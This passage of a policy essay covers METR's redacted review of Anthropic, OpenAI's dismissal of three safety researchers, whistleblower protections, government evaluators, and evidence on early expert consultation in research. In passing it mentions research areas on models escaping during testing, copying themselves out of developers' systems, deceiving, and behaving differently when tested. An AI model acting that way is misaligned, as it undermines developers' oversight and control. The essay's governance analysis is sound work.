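METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These protections stop a company from concealing that it removed evidence, but they don't let other researchers check METR's reasoning.

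Checking would be especially useful here because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might well reach a different conclusion. For now, only METR and Anthropic can examine that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from speeding up further. A government deciding how soon to act would probably want that analysis more than any other part.

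Redaction does not always weaken a report this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Redaction may have mattered more in the later study because its subject, how a company improves its models, was closer to the company's trade secrets.

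Even a heavily redacted review can be better than none. Readers would not have learned that Anthropic's public and private risk reports differed in August if METR had not seen both. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as "less than two".

Governments also don't have to rely on the public version. Anthropic's stated worries are about criminals and competitors, so they don't apply to officials who can keep the information secret. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to obtain the full report. A subpoena could produce the documents, but Congress would still need people who could interpret evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

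### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

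The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

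OpenAI answered publicly on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a breach of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further specifics, according to the Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

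The two accounts agree that the dispute concerned how the researchers handled information and, in Korbak's case, how he dealt with METR, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and why OpenAI acted. An outsider can't settle either question without knowing what information the researchers shared and which policy covered it. OpenAI could have a legitimate reason for strict rules, because a well-meaning employee can still leak something damaging, and a company that can't control its secrets will be less willing to let evaluators in. The researchers could also be right that OpenAI applied its rules selectively, and neither side has published enough to exclude that.

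The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) describes this as a possible "chilling" effect. It could happen even if OpenAI was right about the three. An employee who knows that colleagues were fired over sensitive information, but not what they did wrong, has good reason to tell an evaluator less.

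OpenAI kept its ties with METR and included it in its November agreements. The list of approved employees may help a little, since those on it know they are permitted to talk, but it doesn't help an employee who has seen a problem and isn't on the list.

### Legal protection for people who speak

California's SB 53 bars AI companies from retaliating against employees who report dangers, if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it is breaking SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with similar responsibilities and the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

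This solves part of the problem, because a company contract can't stop an employee with evidence of a serious danger from going to the government. But METR is not a government authority, and this part of the law doesn't protect employees who take a concern to the outside experts most likely to understand it, though other employment laws may help. Embedded evaluators also seem to fall outside it, since they are not the AI company's employees. Employees also often notice something odd long before they can show that it creates a catastrophic risk.

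Companies are the ones required to file incident reports, so no individual has to risk a career. California must also accept reports from members of the public, which would in principle include evaluators. But the law defines an incident so narrowly that it left out the Hugging Face hack. Incident reports also miss much of what governments need to know, such as how fast AI is speeding up research, because it doesn't involve an incident.

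The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice called for an EU reporting channel, and by August 2026 the AI Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive is broader than California's law in that it covers contractors as well as employees. It is less useful where the Act's reach is unclear. For example, an employee might not know whether a model's escape during testing was a breach. Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, where the directive probably can't protect their jobs.

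### Experts on the government's side

Governments can hire technical experts so that officials do not depend on companies to explain the evidence. Britain has gone furthest in doing this, with its AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Burnham quoted the institute's November letter within a day, and few outside experts could reach a head of government that quickly. But the institute relies on companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, because no British law requires companies to show them.

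In the EU, by contrast, the Commission has the legal powers but may lack the people to use them. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). If the AI Office's safety unit had the 100 people that the Code's chairs called for, each working 44 weeks a year, it would have 4,400 person-weeks. Spending a tenth of that time on such studies would allow about 16 a year, enough to examine every leading company more than once. But hiring that many people may be difficult, since AI companies want the same experts and can pay them far more. Those who come from industry will know where to look, but some will also own shares in their former employers or hope to return.

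The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would combine expertise with legal power by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would choose the evaluators, so a company couldn't reject them, pay them or limit them to questions it liked. The evaluators would also see models before the company used them internally.

Resident evaluators would not give the public much more evidence, because the government would have its own reasons to keep secrets. An administration that wanted to promote AI could ignore its evaluators' warnings or appoint people unlikely to give any. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share their outlook. Resident examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Independent evaluators such as METR would remain useful, since they can publish conclusions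 that officials dislike.

The draft would also complement California's SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to a federal authority. That would presumably include a federal evaluator working at the company. Someone with Korbak's job could then report such a danger to an expert on site and have a legal defence if the company objected. For smaller concerns, the employee would still need the company's permission or a broader law.

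## Does consulting experts early change research?

In early consultation, researchers ask experts or intended users for advice before they fix a study's question and design. Supporters hope this makes research more useful by directing it at questions people have. Evidence from health research suggests that advice often changes how researchers carry out a study, but hardly anyone has tested whether the changes make the study better or more widely used.

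Expert advice can affect a study's question, its design or recommendations, and its later use, and each can change without the others. Suppose a team plans to study whether governments should license AI developers. An official might persuade the team to change its question and study incident reports instead. An engineer might prompt a change in design by pointing out that the planned test can't detect the behaviour the team is looking for. Neither change guarantees that a ministry will act on the results.

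The official and the engineer also know different things. The engineer, as a subject expert, can judge whether a claim is true or a method works. The official, as an intended user, knows which decisions are coming up and what the law allows. A team may produce a sound answer that no official has the power to act on if it consults only engineers, or a convenient but wrong one if it consults only officials.

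### A proposal that 66 experts helped to change

AI governance has one fairly clear case. In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed a system for reporting "dual-use capabilities" to the US government. These are abilities of AI models that could do serious harm but might also help with defence. For example, a model that finds security holes in power grid software would help both attackers and the engineers who repair them. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where people who discover a flaw often tell those who can fix it before telling the public. Whoever discovered a dangerous ability would report it to a central coordinator, who would pass serious reports to agencies and companies able to respond.

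The researchers first used desk research to draw up a list of gaps in the existing system and some tentative recommendations. They then tested these on 66 experts from government, companies, civil society and universities. Seven of the experts attended a trial workshop, and the team then switched to individual interviews to reach more busy policymakers and industry staff. It revised the proposal during the interviews, and reports that the final list of gaps and recommendations "differs substantially" from the first.

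The team reported that consultation changed its recommendations a great deal. It probably did not change the research question, since the team had already chosen its subject. In the interviews, many experts independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which the team considered one of its most robust findings. A company unsure of the definition might report too much to avoid liability, or too little if it doubted that the law would protect it.

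The researchers do not say which of their changes were improvements. Some may have corrected mistakes about how an agency works, while others may have removed things the industry disliked. The interviewees included people at AI companies, which would have to make the reports, and people in government, which would have to deal with them. Both groups know things that are hard to learn from documents, and both have a stake in the result. It is also impossible to tell how much the list would have changed if the team had spent the same months reading instead.

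Individual interviews stop one confident person from dominating the discussion, but the experts never hear each other's objections, so the researchers alone decide whose advice to follow when two experts disagree. A Delphi study would avoid this, but it takes several rounds.

The proposal's later use has depended on events outside any adviser's control. The proposal was partly meant to improve a reporting system created by an executive order that is no longer in force. It mainly recommended that Congress appoint the coordinator, and Congress has not passed any of the major frontier AI bills before it.

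Consultation can also change a study's questions while the study is running. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people who work on AI safety, the interviewer's questions "changed gradually" in response to participants' feedback. The later questions may well have been better, but the changes make early and late answers harder to compare.

One personal account comes from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on safety projects. The leader of a project on AI advisers that would help people make wise decisions started with one method in mind, imitation learning, which trains a model to copy examples. By the end, the leader saw many reasonable approaches and credited the camp and conversations with others for a much broader view of what work might be useful. The leader also decided to help build the field as well as do research, partly because funders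 seemed more interested than expected.

This is an anecdote about one person, who might have reached the same views alone. On timing, the leader wonders whether a new field should begin with a period of exploration, in which critics comment only on what to prioritise, and should invite detailed criticism only once it has reasonable proposals. If that is right, a team can consult too early, before its idea is developed enough to withstand an expert's first objection.

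### What patients changed in American health research

The largest body of evidence comes from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of studies that compare medical treatments. PCORI requires the researchers it funds to work with patients, clinicians or other interested people as partners. Most partners are intended users, and very few are policymakers, so the results apply to AI governance only by analogy.

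Consultation sometimes changes a study's question as well as its method. *Methods and impact of engagement in research, from theory to practice* (Forsythe, Heckert and colleagues, 2017) analysed 235 progress reports from the heads of PCORI projects. In 61% of the reports, partners had helped with the research topic or question, and in 75% they had helped choose what to measure. One partner wrote that anxiety "became a study topic when it had not been considered before".

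The partners described a smaller role, with only 33% saying they had worked on the topic or question. Part of the gap arises because each partner reported only on their own work, while the project heads reported on everyone's. But, as Forsythe and colleagues acknowledge, the project heads also had a reason to describe partnership favourably, because they submitted their reports by name to a funder that requires it.

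For a closer look, Maurer, Mangrum and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Influence and Impact of Stakeholder Engagement in Patient-centered Outcomes Research*, interviewed 58 researchers and 51 partners from 58 PCORI projects. They catalogued 387 instances of partners' influence, of which 306 (79%) had an identifiable effect on the study. They sorted the effects into five types:

| Effect on the study | Example | Interviewees who reported it |
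|---|---|---|
| Better fit with the needs of patients and clinicians | Less intrusive questions in a survey | 90% |
| Easier to carry out | More people returned questionnaires | 67% |
| Change in quality | A more comprehensive study | 64% |
| More or better involvement of partners | A handbook for patient partners | 30% |
| Results more relevant to their audience | People were more receptive to the findings | 11% |

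Many of the changes were practical. In one study, people didn't want their blood samples to leave the community, so the researchers arranged for local health services to do the laboratory work. In another, the team had planned to recruit patients in person until a clinic explained that many were farmers who lived two or three hours away. An outside statistician would probably not have known either fact.

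Among the interviewees, 74% described a partner redirecting the study or suggesting something new, while 11% described one simply confirming what the researchers had in mind. A third also described cases where partners had little or no influence, for example because an ethics board's rules didn't allow what they suggested.

The 79% figure is not an estimate for research in general, because Maurer and colleagues gave priority to projects whose heads had already reported that partners influenced the work or took part in several phases. The interviewees also had trouble remembering specific examples, and meetings that changed something are probably easier to remember than meetings that didn't. The interviewers did not work for PCORI, which may have made the interviewees more candid.

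Identifiable effects can also be bad. Some suggestions raised costs or caused delays. Some partners objected to a randomised trial because they wanted every patient to receive the treatment. Agreeing would have made the study more popular with patients but removed the best way to find out whether the treatment worked.

A little evidence suggests that timing matters. Some partners described researchers who had not asked for suggestions early, or had not listened to them, and then had to make extensive revisions that took time and money. These are the partners' own accounts, and people whose advice was ignored are likely to think it would have helped.

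The interviews provide much less evidence about later use. Only 12 of the 109 interviewees mentioned an effect on the relevance of the results, and two-thirds of the projects were still running. The interviews also can't be used to compare advice from subject experts with advice from intended users, because only three of the 51 partners were subject experts. Forsythe and colleagues likewise had too few of each kind of partner to compare them.

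### Why the reviews can't settle it

Reviews of the wider health literature have looked for stronger evidence and found very little. Slattery, Saeri and Bragge (2020), in *Research co-design in health*, examined 23 reviews of studies in which patients, clinicians or other users helped to plan the research. They focused on the period before researchers settle the question and design, so their subject is almost the same as early consultation. They found no experiment that compared patients' health or value for money under this approach with the results of ordinary research. Most evaluations asked participants whether they thought it had helped.

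Five years later, the evidence had hardly improved. *Measuring impacts of patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE)* (Lammons, Buffardi and Marks, 2025) drew on 27 reviews from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Studies often did not report any effects of involving the public. Those that did reported both good and bad effects, but they mostly relied on people's recollections at the end of a project, and few collected information during it.

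The funders' rules partly explain why there are so few comparisons. If every project must involve the public to get funding, there are no similar projects without public involvement for comparison. A requirement can also turn consultation into a formality, with researchers holding a meeting because they need one for their application. An average over all projects would then mix serious and token consultation, and could make the serious kind look useless.

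### Review before the data arrive

Registered reports in psychology offer a clearer comparison. A journal sends a study's question and methods to subject experts for review before any data is collected, when the researchers can still change the design. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees in advance to publish the study whatever it finds.

In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported 96% of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers and 44% in the registered reports. Researchers' predictions aren't right 96% of the time, so the ordinary papers almost certainly left out many failures. This evidence is better than the PCORI interviews because it has a comparison group and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

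Selection may explain part of this gap, because researchers choose whether to submit a registered report. They may prefer the format for ideas they doubt, since it guarantees publication even if the idea fails. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which people often run because they suspect the original finding is wrong. But selection can't easily explain the whole gap, since only about half of the hypotheses succeeded even in the registered reports that weren't replications.

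Registered reports also combine early advice with a promise to publish. A researcher with a guaranteed publication has little reason to hide a failure, even if the reviewers' comments were worthless. The comparison is therefore evidence for the combination, and a journal that adopted only the early advice might see a much smaller effect. Reviewers also usually receive a question that the researchers have already chosen, so registered reports provide little evidence about whether advice leads to better questions.

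### When advisers set the agenda

Consultation can also influence what a whole field works on. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which kinds of technical research on AI safety and security most deserve funding. They divided the field into 105 areas and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about, and 53 responded.

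The researchers rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, such as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

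Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked highest. Six of the top ten areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including tests for deception and for help with biological weapons. Theoretical work ranked near the bottom, but most of it was machine learning theory, such as why very large networks learn as well as they do, rather than AI safety theory. The ranking is therefore not a judgment of arguments like Omohundro's.

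The exact order means very little. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have scored 19.8 and come third. An answer of 3 would have put it sixth. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

The definitions also influenced the result. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems scored 4.00 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which gave it an overall score of 11. This is one of the areas closest to what lawmakers mean by loss of control, yet a funder who worked down the list from the top would never reach it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of two years and $10 million counts against long-term work, and they list areas like this one separately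 for funders with more money and patience.

The survey's respondents were also almost all subject experts. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, only one worked mainly for a government. The respondents rated areas in which they had expertise, and people who have spent years on a problem tend to think it important and worth funding. Officials might have given more weight to whatever a regulator has to check next year.

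A year later, in May 2026, a much larger group of more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to a consensus on research priorities at a conference in Singapore. The organisers circulated a draft based on earlier reviews of the field and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The final version shares many priorities with the survey, such as tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to monitor AI agents.

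The most visible change from the 2025 edition was a new main heading for society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. The organisers attributed this to the growing number of incidents, so those incidents may have changed the agenda more than the consultation did. The organisers also set out to record points of broad agreement, so an idea that only half the participants found promising would have had little chance of a prominent place.

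Agreement between documents like these is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people help write many of them. Bengio, for example, sat on the Singapore steering committee, and the draft drew on the international report he leads. Neither the survey nor the consensus includes evidence that it changed funders' or researchers' plans.

### What advice costs

Consultation takes time. The 2024 reporting proposal describes its interviews as by far the longest phase of the project. If each of the 59 individual interviews took three hours to arrange, hold and write up, those alone would take one person 177 hours, or more than four weeks of work. Such a delay matters more in AI than in most fields, because a developer may replace a model before the team studying it finishes its interviews.

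Co-production, in which users share decisions throughout a project, has even greater drawbacks. The reviews that Slattery and colleagues examined describe extra spending, arguments between researchers and users, and a loss of scientific rigour. In one stroke trial, members of the public recommended measuring additional outcomes, and the researchers had to devise unvalidated measures. Something similar could easily happen in AI research. If officials asked a team for a single safety score to put in a rule, the team might produce a number that doesn't measure safety.

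Consultation can also leave people with a lower opinion of research. Some users in these reviews felt that researchers had not listened to them and had involved them only for show, so a team that has already made up its mind would do better not to consult anyone.

Advisers may also steer a study towards their own interests. The people who know most about dangerous AI capabilities often work for the companies that would have to report them. A company that gives researchers access to its models has extra leverage, because it can withdraw that access. The health service organisations that co-funded projects at Lomas's Canadian foundation had similar leverage. Researchers can limit this risk by publishing the advice they received and their plans from before and after the consultation, so that readers can see who changed what.

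Even good advice can lower a field's chance of success if everyone follows it. Suppose ten teams each try a different way of detecting deception in AI models, and each way has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Suppose the teams then consult the same experts, who correctly say that another approach has a 20% chance. If all ten teams switch to it and succeed or fail together, each team doubles its own chance of success, but the field's chance falls from 65% to 20%.

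Real teams working on the same approach would not always succeed or fail together, so the loss would be smaller than in the example. Funders still have a reason to give different teams different advisers, or to let some teams work without one.

### Research that nobody has asked for yet

A more basic objection is that policymakers can't ask for research on a problem they haven't noticed. Dye argues in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* that academics are most valuable in this situation. Think tanks and government agencies depend on donors or politicians who want the work to be used, so they tend to wait until a subject is on the political agenda. Academics win promotion by impressing other academics with original work, so they can study a problem that may never interest politicians. When politicians suddenly do take an interest, those academics are among the few people who know about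 the problem.

Dye tested this on witnesses at around 60,000 hearings of the US Congress between 1969 and 2021. Dye measured how new an issue was by comparing each hearing's summary with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. One measure counted words that had never appeared before, such as "blockchain" when it was first mentioned. Another measured how much the summary differed in meaning from recent ones, so that a switch from "global warming" to "climate change" would not count as a new issue.

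Academics from research universities made up a larger share of the witnesses when the issue was new. Their share was about three to six percentage points higher for a fairly unfamiliar subject than for a fairly familiar one. Think tanks and federal agencies made up a smaller share when the issue was new, so Congress was not simply calling more experts of every kind. Dye concludes that pressure on academics to follow policymakers' current needs could destroy what makes them useful.

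The hearings are consistent with this argument but don't test its last step, because Dye did not compare academics who consulted policymakers with academics who didn't, and an invitation to testify is only weak evidence that the testimony was useful. Researchers can also consult officials about a study's design without letting them choose its subject.

The history of AI safety theory partly supports Dye. Omohundro described his chess robot in 2008, 15 years before governments met at Bletchley, and officials were unlikely to have asked for such a paper then. But much of the later theory was developed on web forums and funded by a few donors, outside the peer review system that Dye credits. Freedom from current political demand may have been what mattered, and people outside academia can have that too.

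Arms control offers a case for considering policymakers' needs even before they express them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles and introduced a new kind of on-site inspection. One method was to station inspectors permanently at the gates of a missile factory to check what came out. Gottemoeller (2007) revisits this history in *LOOKING BACK* for its lessons about verification.

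In *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, Henrietta Toivanen explains that specialists had developed these methods before the subject came up in the negotiations, so the methods were ready when political positions shifted. Toivanen's main finding is that this preparation had an important effect, "but only after a period of latency". Anyone who judged the research by its influence during that period would have considered it a failure.

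Research can also succeed after policymakers ask for it. Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958, but negotiators had no reliable way to detect underground explosions. In 1960 the American president announced a larger research programme into detecting them, and the seismic methods it produced later helped make it possible to verify a complete ban. Even so, states did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

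The missile treaty is a single success that Toivanen chose after the fact. Specialists may have developed many other methods for treaties that nobody ever negotiated. The case is also compatible with Dye's argument, since in both the useful knowledge existed before politicians wanted it. But Dye's academics choose what to study by following the interests of their own discipline, while the verification specialists chose something they expected negotiators to need.

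AI has problems of the second sort. Any treaty that limited training would need outside checks on large training runs, which Reuel and colleagues found missing in 2024. Researchers could consult arms-control officials about what such checks would have to prove before any government proposes a treaty. But nuclear weapons were largely a government technology, and the officials who needed the methods could pay for them and test them on their own equipment. Private companies own most of the equipment an AI check would have to cover.

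### An experiment that could settle it

Slattery and colleagues say that a proper test would compare similar projects with and without co-design, follow their use for three to five years, or do both. A large funder of AI safety and governance research could do both. Suppose it chose 200 projects over several funding rounds, before the teams had fixed their questions, and divided them at random into four groups of 50:

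| | No intended users | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| **No subject experts** | Team revises its plan alone | Team consults officials or others who might use the results |
| **Subject experts** | Team consults researchers in the field | Team consults both |

The teams working alone would get the same extra time and money as the teams that consulted someone, because most people improve a plan when they return to it after a month. If 70% of the teams that consulted someone changed their question and 50% of the teams working alone did too, consultation would account for only the difference of 20 percentage points.

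The experiment would then measure the three effects separately:

1. Each team writes down its question, design and expected recommendations before it learns which group it is in, and again six weeks later.
2. Judges who advised none of the teams read both versions without knowing which came first or which group the team was in. They rate how sound each version is and how useful the answer would be.
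3. When the projects end, other researchers try to reproduce a random sample of the findings.
4. For five years, the funder's staff record whether any law, code, standard or company policy uses the results.

The judges' ratings would show whether the changes were improvements, which the 2024 reporting proposal could not. Attempts to reproduce the findings would show whether pleasing users had made the research less rigorous. The funder could also count how many different questions each group chose. If the teams that consulted experts had concentrated on a few popular areas, that would support the worry about convergence.

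This design lets the funder compare all 100 projects that consulted subject experts with the 100 that didn't, and do the same for intended users. If consultation raised the share of projects that influenced a rule from 20% to 40%, the experiment would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting the difference. If it raised the share only to 30%, the experiment would probably miss the difference, so a null result would not prove that consultation has no effect.

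The funder would have to keep teams in different groups from sharing advice, which is difficult in a field where so many people know each other. It would also need officials willing to advise 100 projects, though each official could advise several. Results on questions and designs would arrive within months, but results on how the research was later used would take five years, and by then the models the teams had studied would be long out of date.
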